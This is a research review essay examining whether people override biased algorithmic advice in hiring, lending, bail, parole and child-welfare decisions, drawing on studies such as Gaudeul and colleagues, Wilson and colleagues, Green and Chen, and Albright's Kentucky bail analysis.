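Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 from a discriminatory one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done. Those in human resources earned four points for each sum the applicant had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points (worth €4.30), and bankers earned whatever the borrower repaid.

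The researchers told participants in the discriminatory group that the system took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the fair group that relying on their system would prevent discrimination. Participants also saw a table of the system's preferences, and plus and minus signs beside the characteristics of each pair of applicants. On one example screen, the man has two plus signs for his gender and the woman has two minus signs for hers.

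Before the experiment, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that people would follow the fair AI more often, but participants did not. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time with either AI, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Participants made more than 5,600 choices with each kind of AI, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large difference.

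Professionals ignored the fair AI just as often as the discriminatory one, so the 55% doesn't show that they saw the discrimination and refused to go along with it. Without the fair AI for comparison, the figure would have been easy to misread that way.

Ignoring the advice also cost them money. In human resources, participants with the discriminatory AI chose people who had completed 59.9 sums on average, and following its advice would have raised this to 64.8. The difference was worth about €0.84. Bankers with the discriminatory AI gave up about €0.43. The losses with the fair AI were smaller, at about €0.22 and €0.33. (The models may look better here than they would with new applicants, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group.)

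The discriminatory advice was therefore more profitable, but it seems unlikely that participants disliked the prejudice and put up with it for the money. They had no feedback on how their choices turned out, and they rated the two kinds of AI as equally accurate. More surprisingly, they also rated them as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

Some participants may still have discounted the sexist part of the advice and accepted the rest. After adjustment for the other grades and the applicants' characteristics, the AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence on choices, while its grades for nationality clearly pushed choices toward Germans. An average could also hide opposite reactions, including those of people who followed the advice only when it suited their own prejudices (selective adherence).

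The experiment isn't a perfect test of whether people reject prejudice, because the two kinds of AI often gave different advice about the same pair.

### Weak advice can still change who gets chosen

Although participants mostly ignored the AI, it affected which applicants they favored. They favored women when they had no advice, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women, according to the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The longer report shows that this reversal was more pronounced among male participants than among female ones. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

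Women almost certainly did better under these professionals' decisions than they would have if the professionals had always followed the discriminatory models, which strongly favored men. But women did better still when the professionals had no AI at all, so the professionals did not fully correct the AI's prejudice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, although European law relies on it partly for that purpose.

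Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why professionals might not object to a prejudiced system. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. One said that whether to favor certain applicants depended on company policy. Another asked whether the system was supposed to take the candidate's side or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

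This may describe real workplaces better than it explains the experiment. The participants had no employer to please, and anyone who cared only about profit should have followed the AI more. When Gaudeul and colleagues asked all 1,411 participants how much fairness mattered to them compared with efficiency, the average answer was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, slightly favoring fairness. People who said they cared more about fairness did not respond differently to the AI's grades.

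The interviewees' other complaints fit the low adherence better, and they are reasons to ignore even a fair system. Interviewees thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, doubted that it could assess an interview, and wanted to know how its past advice had turned out.

### Prejudice that nobody mentioned

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at the University of Washington, found almost the opposite level of adherence. It asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's study group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified,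 and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

Participants did the first round without advice and the next three with it. In one of these three, the simulated AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. In another, it was moderately prejudiced, favoring one group about as often as three real language models had favored White candidates when ranking résumés. In the remaining round, it was severely prejudiced, recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers did not mention prejudice until the end. They told participants they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's choices and made decisions more efficient.

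Participants showed no significant preference between White and non-White candidates when they received no AI advice or balanced advice. When the advice was severely prejudiced, they favored the same group as the AI about 90% of the time for high-status jobs, whether or not that group was White, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. They matched moderate prejudice even more closely. For example, when the AI favored White candidates for high-status jobs in about 74% of cases, participants favored them in 75%.

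The choices behind the 90% figure were less extreme than it suggests. A participant who picked three of the four qualified candidates was only deciding which one to leave out. "Favoring White candidates" meant choosing two White people and one non-White person. Someone choosing at random would do this half the time, so the 90% can be roughly compared with the 55% in the European experiment. But participants could follow the AI without rejecting an entire group, because they could choose both candidates it recommended and still interview one it had not recommended.

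People often followed the AI's advice even when they rated it as poor quality. Among these people, the predicted chance of favoring White candidates for high-status jobs was 44.6 percentage points lower when the AI severely favored non-White candidates than when there was no AI.

There was one exception, in an exploratory analysis. People who said the advice was unimportant to them hardly changed their choices when its prejudice matched a common stereotype, such as favoring White candidates for high-status jobs. When the prejudice went against the stereotype, they changed their choices about as much as everyone else. Perhaps people recognize a familiar prejudice more easily.

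Wilson and colleagues also tested whether a common exercise from workplace bias training would help. Participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they sort words and pictures into categories. Researchers infer that people associate White people with status if they sort faster when White faces, rather than other faces, share a category with high-status words. Half of the participants took the test before screening résumés, and the others took it afterward.

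Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13% higher. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the difference was in low-status jobs, where their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between particular groups was.

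This isn't good evidence that the test made people resist a prejudiced AI. The significant effect was on how participants treated high-status and low-status jobs across all rounds, including those with no advice or balanced advice. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. If the test worked, it may have simply made people think about race before they chose.

### Why adherence differed so much

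The two experiments differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Human resources and banking professionals | Members of the public, recruited online |
| What they knew about the prejudice | The researchers described it | Nothing until the end |
| How severe it was | Gender and nationality counted alongside four other facts | In the severe condition, race alone determined which qualified candidates the AI recommended |
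| Applicants | Differed in education, income and other facts | About equally qualified |
| Pay | Depended on a chosen applicant's performance | $8.65 whatever they chose |
| Agreement with the advice | About 55% when the AI preferred one applicant by two grades | About 90% for severe prejudice and high-status jobs |

The European professionals resisted a prejudice they knew about, while the American participants went along with one they hadn't been told about. This difference might explain part of the 90%, since some of the Americans would probably have resisted if someone had told them that the AI was choosing by race. But it can't explain why the Europeans also ignored the fair AI.

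How severe the prejudice is doesn't explain much either. The American participants copied moderate prejudice at least as closely as severe prejudice. Severity does affect how much harm the copying causes, because an AI that always favors one group can shift more decisions than one that favors it three-quarters of the time.

Pay is a more plausible reason. The American participants earned the same whatever they chose, so following the AI was the easiest way to finish. The European professionals could earn more by choosing well, and they had no evidence that the AI chose better than they did, so the incentive may have encouraged them to trust their own judgment. The effect was probably modest, since paying people for accuracy in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' small follow-up did not change how much they used a program's predictions.

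The task probably mattered most. When four candidates are about equally good and one must be eliminated, a recommendation can break the tie, and following it doesn't seem to sacrifice anything. The European professionals cared about the differences between the applicants they saw, so they often had their own reason to prefer one.

The participants had also thought about those reasons beforehand, because the researchers had asked them how much each characteristic mattered and which type of applicant they preferred, then shown them a table of their answers. People who have just stated their views may be less willing to give them up. The questions may also have made discrimination seem normal by presenting gender and nationality as ordinary criteria. Only 17% of the professionals said gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10% said the same of nationality. The others considered these criteria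 relevant themselves, so they had little reason to be shocked when an AI used them.

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributed. A useful next step would be to repeat the résumé task but tell only half of the participants about the prejudice.

### Correcting the scores without noticing the pattern

People can correct prejudiced advice even when nobody tells them it is prejudiced. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 people, mostly in Germany, to help select a manager and a software developer. Each participant saw eight male applicants for each job, with a photo, a short work history and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. They could change any score. For half of the participants, the scores depended only on qualifications. For the others, applicants with Turkish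 names scored 10 percentage points lower than equally qualified Germans.

Participants who saw the prejudiced scores made larger changes overall, and their changes tended to counter the prejudice. Compared with changes to unprejudiced scores, theirs brought each Turkish applicant about four points closer to his German counterpart on average, which closed less than half of the gap. The final shortlist they saw contained no Turkish applicants, and 60% of these participants were dissatisfied with it, compared with 50% of those who saw unprejudiced scores and an unprejudiced shortlist.

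Yet only 54 of the 130 people who saw the prejudiced scores said afterward that the algorithm had favored Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who saw unprejudiced scores said the same, which suggests that some of the 54 were guessing. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report prejudice.

This suggests that many participants corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing a pattern. A participant who sees two men with nearly identical careers but scores 10 points apart can fix the lower score without thinking about ethnicity. This counts as overriding prejudiced advice, but the participant may simply have been correcting an error.

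It also helps explain why these participants did better than the Americans, who didn't know about the prejudice either. These participants saw a lower number for the same qualifications, which looks like a mistake. The Americans saw only which of two equally good candidates was recommended, and since one had to be left out, the recommendation didn't look like a mistake.

People who noticed the prejudice were more likely to be dissatisfied with the shortlist. For the manager's job, 43 of the 54 who noticed it (80%) were dissatisfied, compared with 40 of the 76 who did not (53%). But the researchers asked about prejudice only at the end, so some people may have disliked the shortlist first and noticed the prejudice only when they looked for a reason.

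### Does it help to make the prejudice visible?

Explaining an algorithm's recommendations might help people notice prejudice they would otherwise miss. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Participants read short biographies and judged each person's occupation with the help of an AI. Some saw explanations that highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction. These words were either relevant to the job or plainly related to gender, such as "she".

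When the explanations highlighted gendered words, participants thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more, including when its advice matched gender stereotypes. This is the clearest experimental evidence that people reject advice because it seems prejudiced. Highlighting these words may have worked better than the European disclosure because a pronoun obviously has nothing to do with someone's occupation, while an applicant's gender can seem useful to a person paid to predict performance.

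But the explanations did not help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rejected good recommendations along with bad ones. When the highlighted words seemed relevant, participants trusted the AI more and accepted more of its stereotypical mistakes. This is a serious weakness because a prejudiced algorithm can rely on innocent-looking facts that differ between men and women, without using openly gendered words. An explanation that lists those facts will make its advice look more legitimate.

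People can override a prejudiced algorithm more often without overriding it in the right cases. Suppose an algorithm accepts 60 of 100 women, and 10 of the 40 it rejects would have been accepted if they were men. A recruiter who knows about the prejudice but can't tell which women it affected might accept 10 of the 40 at random. The acceptance rate for women rises to 70%, the same as it would have been without prejudice. But on average, only 2.5 of the 10 women the recruiter accepts were rejected because of prejudice. The other 7.5 were rejected for legitimate reasons, and 7.5 of the women the algorithm wronged are still rejected.

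This recruiter has eliminated the discrimination by the usual statistical measures, but she has done little for most of the women who suffered it. To help more of them, she would need to know what the algorithm would have recommended for each woman if that woman had been a man, or have enough information of her own to judge each woman's qualifications.

A newer experiment tried to show people an AI's prejudice directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. The researchers changed the race and sex on the profiles so that the groups had the same criminal histories and reoffending rates. Every participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with both advice and a chart showing how much the AI supposedly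 discriminated by race and which facts contributed to that discrimination.

The charts barely changed how often people followed the advice. Agreement fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates narrowed. It averaged 26.6 percentage points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and charts. The gap between male and female candidates fell similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

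There is probably a simpler explanation. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts, so they judged four, eight and 16 people of each race. Luck matters more in small samples. A participant with no racial prejudice at all might easily get three of four Black candidates right and only two of four White ones, which counts as a gap of 25 points. If a person judges n candidates from each group and has the same chance p of being right about any of them, the average gap from luck alone is roughly

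0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.6, this gives gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions. The observed racial gaps were slightly smaller than this in every condition, so the whole decline could have happened even if the charts had no effect. Daish and colleagues write that their pre-study simulation found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but the calculation suggests otherwise. A convincing version of the study would have the same number of decisions in every condition.

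The experiment also couldn't show whether people override in the right cases. By design, the advice was right half the time for every group, and the amount of prejudice shown on each chart was randomly generated, so a chart showing severe discrimination did not indicate whether the recommendation beside it was wrong. Participants identified the amount of prejudice correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, and they found the system harder to use with the charts than without them.

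### Child-welfare workers and a racial gap

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which families to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of Black children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

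This difference is large and involves trained staff with real responsibility for children. After the paper appeared, the county supplied an updated dataset and different instructions for preparing it. The researchers repeated their analysis with these, and the main result held.

The workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the algorithm's would have been, which counts in favor of leaving the decision to them. But this doesn't mean that they noticed the algorithm's disparities and overrode it to reduce them. The 20-point gap is simulated, because the algorithm never made the decisions by itself. If the workers had ignored the scores and decided as they always had, with a gap of 9 points, the comparison would have looked the same.

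The interviews do suggest that the workers adjusted for the algorithm, since they described looking at a family's whole situation and making allowances for what the algorithm couldn't take into account. But this sounds more like using information the algorithm lacked than objecting to racial prejudice. If the algorithm relied too heavily on records that are more common for Black families, a worker who looked past those records would narrow the racial gap whether or not she was thinking about race.

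A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the workers investigated the right families. They could have narrowed it by sparing Black families who posed no danger, by missing Black children who were in danger, or by investigating more white families. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed than those on disparity. Accuracy is also difficult to measure, because researchers judge decisions by later events, such as a child's removal from home, that depend partly on whether anyone investigated.

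Still, unlike the participants in most of the experiments, the child-welfare workers could learn things about each family that weren't in the algorithm's data. The European professionals and the parole participants saw only the facts on the screen, so, like the people in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, they had little basis for deciding which recommendations were wrong.

### Why known prejudice may not provoke a reaction

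People may also fail to act on an algorithm's prejudice because it angers them less than a person's prejudice would. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023), reports eight studies about gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they were less likely to think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. This was true of technology workers as well as the general public.

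This could help explain why professionals in the European experiment rated a system as no less fair after reading that it discriminated. If they take unfairness to mean hostility toward women or foreigners, a model that calculates averages may not seem unfair to them. But an applicant can lose a job to discrimination whether or not hostility is behind it.

Other work fits this explanation. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study in which Maryam Ghasemaghaei and Nima Kordzadeh found that decision-makers don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They also cite an experiment by Ekaterina Jussupow and co-authors in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. Perhaps people object to an algorithm's behavior only once they connect it with a form of discrimination they already recognize.

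However, the link between outrage and overrides is still a guess. Bigman and colleagues asked people to react to discrimination that had already happened, not to decide whether to follow a recommendation. A recruiter might reject prejudiced advice without feeling outrage because she thinks it will lead to a bad hire, or follow it despite being furious because her employer told her to.

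## Do people's own prejudices decide which advice they override?

Prejudice probably shapes some overrides, but few studies show this clearly. Kentucky's bail judges rejected the same lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed it less often. In a Dutch experiment, participants were more willing to accept an unfavorable forecast when the teacher it described was from an ethnic minority, but civil servants who later did the same task were not.

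### How a neutral algorithm can lead to unequal decisions

Selective adherence, or following advice only when it fits one's own beliefs or stereotypes, can make decisions unequal even when the algorithm treats groups equally. Suppose a tool gives 100 white and 100 Black defendants the same score and recommends no money bail for all 200. Without the tool, Judge Adams would have demanded money from 60 defendants in each group. The recommendation changes her mind about 40 of those 60 white defendants, because she readily believes they are safe to release, but about only 20 of the 60 Black defendants. She therefore demands money from 20 white defendants and 40 Black defendants.

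Judge Baker's overrides look exactly the same, but she arrived at them differently. Without the advice, she would have demanded money from 30 white and 60 Black defendants. She changes her mind after seeing the recommendation in a third of those cases in each group.

| | White defendants (of 100) | Black defendants (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Adams: money bail without advice | 60 | 60 |
| Adams: changes her mind | 40 | 20 |
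| Adams: overrides | 20 | 40 |
| Baker: money bail without advice | 30 | 60 |
| Baker: changes her mind | 10 | 20 |
| Baker: overrides | 20 | 40 |

Only Adams shows selective adherence. Baker may well be prejudiced, since she started with a gap of 30 points, but the recommendation narrowed it to 20. Adams had no gap until the recommendation created one. Although their override records are identical, someone who wanted to reduce racial disparities should take the tool away from Adams and let Baker keep it.

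For a lenient recommendation, a group's override rate is

override rate = a × (1 − c),

where a is the share of the group that the judge would have treated harshly without advice, and c is the share of those people about whom she changes her mind. Selective adherence is a difference between groups in c, but override rates can also differ because a does. Harsh advice works the other way around: a judge like Adams would accept "detain" more readily for the group she distrusts.

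### Teachers, civil servants and police officers in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in Dutch experiments. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

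The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and to about the same degree whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. This suggests that people follow advice selectively in general, and that algorithms don't cause or remove this tendency.

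The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. The sample was larger than before, so too few participants is an unlikely explanation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. In that scandal, Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over it in January 2021, shortly before the experiment.

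That explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal, so they couldn't separate its effect from other differences between officials and other people, such as training or practice in making such decisions. The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment also gives some reason to doubt it, because professionals who read that their AI discriminated followed it just as often. But a scandal that brings down a government is a much stronger warning than a paragraph of instructions. If Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right, the scandal's protective effect may wear off as officials forget it.

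Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

The researchers varied only whether the advice matched the officer's judgment and whether it came with an explanation, so this experiment did not directly test the effect of stereotypes, though it is sometimes grouped with work on them. It is often sensible to trust advice more when it agrees with your own judgment. If an officer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and a system does so 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, they are right about 90% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the system is right only about 37% of the time, so an officer who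 knew these figures should keep his own view.

If the officer's first judgment is prejudiced, the same reasonable rule preserves the prejudice, because the advice that could have corrected it is the advice the officer finds least believable. So people can follow advice selectively without treating the advice itself unfairly, if they are too confident in a biased opinion they already hold.

### Predicting the risk of Black and white defendants

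*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the most detailed experiment on race. Green and Chen built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 American felony defendants, using age, type of offense, prior arrests, prior convictions and missed court dates. They asked 554 people online to estimate the chance that real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Each participant judged 25 defendants, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and earned more for accurate predictions. About half saw the tool's prediction, and everyone saw the facts it used, plus the defendant's race and gender.

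Participants who saw the tool's prediction went above it for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, so they were 36.4% more likely to deviate upward for Black defendants. They went below it for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. They matched it for 40.8% of defendants of each race, so the agreement rate alone would not have shown the disparity.

The defendant's race had no significant relationship with the deviations once Green and Chen accounted for the other facts about each case, even though the pattern looks like racial prejudice. Participants raised their risk estimates for people with more arrests, convictions or missed court dates, and the Black defendants had more of these on average. The tool's prediction already included those facts, so the participants were counting them twice. They would probably have treated a white defendant with the same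 record in much the same way. A warning about stereotypes might do little to prevent this kind of error, and telling people what the score already includes might help more.

Green and Chen's other analysis comes closer to testing selective adherence. A control group had judged the same 500 defendants without the tool, which gave the researchers an estimate of what people would have predicted without advice. For each defendant, they calculated

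influence = (average with tool − average without tool) / (tool's prediction − average without tool).

This measure of influence works like weight on advice, except that it compares two groups of people instead of one person's estimates before and after. When the tool's prediction was lower than the control group's, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the tool's prediction was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, and race still mattered after the researchers accounted for the other facts. Participants accepted higher predictions more readily for Black defendants, as selective adherence would predict, but they didn't resist lower predictions for them.

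The practical effect was small. When the tool raised people's risk estimates, the average increase was 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. That difference is statistically significant if the analysis counts every prediction separately, but not if it treats each defendant as one observation. The racial difference in influence also appeared only for defendants whose risk the tool rated about 10 points higher than the control group did. At larger gaps, the tool influenced predictions equally for both races.

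The tool also improved predictions about equally for Black and white defendants. People with access to it closed 58.7% of the gap between the control group's accuracy score and the tool's for Black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. On average, they would have done better by copying the tool, and only 23.7% of them beat it.

### Release recommendations in Kentucky

Real bail decisions in Kentucky show a larger racial gap than this experiment does. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) analyzed 383,080 bail decisions about men between July 2009 and June 2013, roughly two years on either side of the 2011 law. After the law took effect, judges overrode the recommendation of no money bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level.

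Albright measured how much the racial gap widened after the law, then added possible explanations one at a time. Accounting for the charges and the defendants' records barely changed the result. She then compared only people who had come before the same judge in the same month. This removed most of the widening for low-risk defendants, so it came mainly from differences between judges. Some of the widening remained for moderate-risk defendants. The same judge, in the same month, seems to have treated Black and white defendants with similar recorded facts differently, and Albright found no such gap before the law.

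One possible explanation for the moderate-risk result is that judges heard the label but not the score. A judge guessing whether a defendant was near the bottom of the moderate range (6 points) or the top (13) might have used race as a clue, since Black defendants had higher scores on average. Albright connects this to a theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who argue that simplifying a prediction gives decision-makers a reason to consider which group a person belongs to. A judge could do this without disliking Black defendants, but it would still disadvantage a Black defendant with a score of 6.

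The March 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares defendants with the same underlying score, not just the same label. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the chance of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had been released without money bail at similar rates. Kentucky as a whole therefore resembled Judge Adams, in that the racial gap appeared only after the recommendations began.

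If judges had always followed the recommendations, 94.8% of white and 91.5% of Black defendants would have received lenient bail, a gap of 3.3 points that comes from their different risk levels. In practice, according to Albright's slides on the study, 46% and 36.7% did, a gap of 9.3 points. Judges' discretion reduced the share who received lenient bail in both groups, and reduced it more among Black defendants.

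But most of this gap came from differences between judges, so Kentucky as a whole could resemble Adams even if few of its judges did. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judge gives lenient bail to half of each group. Another county has 500 of each, and its judge gives lenient bail to 30% of each group. Neither judge treats the races differently, but across both counties about 43% of white defendants get lenient bail, compared with 33% of Black defendants.

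The actual judges followed a similar pattern. Those whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded to the recommendation by 3.8 points less, a reduction of about a quarter from the average effect. Albright considered whether the judges' race, experience or elections, or local population and crime rates, could explain the pattern, and concluded that the recommendation may protect a judge's reputation less in more racially mixed places. Megan Stevenson, the first to study the law, also found that racial gaps could widen because judges in different places responded differently.

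Whether this counts as prejudice depends partly on how the word is defined. If judges are stricter with everyone because many of the people they see are Black, then race is affecting their decisions, including those about white defendants. Training each judge to treat Black and white defendants equally would leave most of the gap in place. Getting judges in different counties to follow the recommendation at similar rates would reduce it more.

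The April 2025 version of Albright's paper focuses on the overall effect of recommendations and has no section on race, so the figures by race are less settled than the main finding that recommendations change decisions.

### Judges and poor defendants

A defendant's wealth, like race, can change how people use a risk score. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence an imaginary defendant, described as either relatively poor or relatively affluent, with or without a risk assessment. Receiving the assessment made judges less likely to jail the affluent defendant and more likely to jail the poor one.

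This experiment shows that the same information can shift judges' decisions in opposite directions depending on whom it describes, a more extreme result than Green and Chen's. It doesn't measure overrides, because the assessment included no recommendation that judges could reject. The participants were actual judges, although the sentences were hypothetical.

The result could arise even if judges don't dislike poor people. A judge deciding how much punishment someone deserves may see poverty as a hardship that makes the crime more understandable. If a risk assessment then leads her to consider whether the defendant will commit another crime, she may count the same poverty against him, as a reason to expect one. If this explanation is right, the problem would be hard to fix by making the assessment more accurate.

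### Could the unequal treatment be justified?

A judge accused of selective adherence might reply that she had good reasons in each case. She has information that the algorithm lacks. If threats against witnesses, for example, are more common in one group's cases, she will override lenient advice more often for that group even if she isn't prejudiced. The groups may also differ in their charges or records in ways that the algorithm captures badly. How well this reply works depends on the study's design.

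In the Dutch teacher experiments and the one by Skeem and colleagues, participants in different conditions read about people who differed only in ethnicity or wealth, so neither private information nor a different mix of cases can explain the results. Participants could still have treated group membership as evidence, by guessing that a poor defendant is riskier than an affluent one with the same record. That guess relies on a stereotype, even though the person making it might attribute it to experience.

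Green and Chen's participants had no private information either, because they saw only the facts the tool used, plus race and gender. But the defendants were real, and the Black and white defendants had different records. The researchers could adjust for these differences statistically, but that is a weaker control than giving both groups the same records.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that judges acted on facts missing from the data in Kentucky, where there was no randomization. Still, judges there made their decisions in short phone calls with a court officer, and Albright had data on the charges and criminal histories that the officers passed on, so the judges probably knew little that the data left out. Any hidden difference between the groups should also have produced a gap before the law took effect in June 2011. But a difference could have existed then without affecting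 decisions, because judges gave lenient bail in only about a third of cases. When the law pushed them to release more people, they had to choose among riskier defendants, and facts that had never affected a decision may have started to matter.

Angelova and colleagues relied on the nearly random assignment of judges, which also deals with different mixes of cases. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) use such assignment in New York City to estimate how often white and Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. They then compare release rates for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of these defendants. Private information that accurately identified risky defendants could not produce this result, because the people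 compared would have behaved the same way.

Arnold and colleagues measure unequal treatment from any source, so their figure includes the effects of dislike, false stereotypes and reliance on facts that correlate with race. It covers release decisions in general and doesn't show whether judges used algorithmic advice selectively.

Angelova and colleagues found that after judges handled one person's arrest for a violent crime, they became stricter toward other defendants, almost entirely non-white ones. Private information about those defendants can hardly explain this change.

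The Dane County trial allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare how showing the judge the advice affected decisions about each group of defendants. In their early report, Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions but appeared to widen the differences between men and women. This preliminary result comes from one judge, but it suggests that the racial pattern in Kentucky isn't inevitable.

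### Recent results that don't fit

In Wilson and colleagues' 2025 résumé experiment, participants followed an AI that favored non-White candidates for high-status jobs about as readily as one that favored White candidates. If people mainly accepted advice that suits their stereotypes, participants would have resisted the first AI. Those who called the advice unimportant were an exception, but they resisted the stereotypical prejudice, which is the opposite of what we would expect if stereotypes decided which advice people accept.

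The European experiment of the same year is more ambiguous. When the advice was discriminatory, male professionals turned against female applicants more than female professionals did, which fits selective adherence. But the result could also arise if men viewed the applicants differently to begin with, the problem that separates Baker from Adams. Participants' previously stated preferences might help distinguish between these two explanations.

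Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict in the findings. Prejudice can make people reject advice only if it first leads them to a different answer, and many of Wilson and colleagues' participants probably had no firm opinion that the AI's advice could contradict. The Dutch police officers, by contrast, had professional intuitions, and a bail judge has usually seen hundreds of similar cases.

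Evidence on actual judges is still sparse. In their 2026 review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report substantial gaps in knowledge about how judges differ in their responses to advice, and conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. When a tool changes few decisions, selective adherence can't add much to existing disparities. Kentucky's recommendation changed roughly 15 of every 100 decisions it covered, which left far more room for unequal treatment.

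## Do people override in order to help the person affected?

Mercy probably explains some overrides. In Virginia, judges gave defendants under 23 shorter sentences than older defendants with the same risk score. But the same judges rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations to spare someone jail or prison, so a wish to help defendants can't have been their main reason for overriding it.

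### Accepting the prediction but rejecting the advice

The hypothesis is that a decision-maker departs from harsh advice because this leaves the affected person better off, even if she accepts the prediction behind the advice. Suppose a judge sends a defendant to jail only if

p × H > w × L.

Here p is the probability that he will commit another crime if she spares him, H is the harm that crime would do, L is what he would lose by going to jail, and w is the weight she gives to his losses compared with harm to others.

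Suppose two men each have a 40% risk and H is 10, so the left side is 4 for both. The judge counts a defendant's losses in full (w = 1). If jailed, the older man would lose 3 and the younger man would lose 5, because he would have to leave college. She jails the older man but not the younger one, without doubting either prediction.

Another judge might spare the younger man because she thinks his real risk is only 20%. Good evidence for the algorithm's 40% figure could change her mind. That evidence wouldn't affect the first judge's decision, but she might change it if she learned that the man had already dropped out.

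A judge who gives extra weight to every defendant's losses will be lenient toward all of them, which is hard to distinguish from a general preference for jailing fewer people. Mercy is easier to detect when a judge's leniency toward defendants with the same predicted risk depends on who they are.

### Virginia's tool for keeping people out of prison

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) looked for this pattern in Virginia's felony courts. In 1994, the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and later introduced a risk tool to choose which ones.

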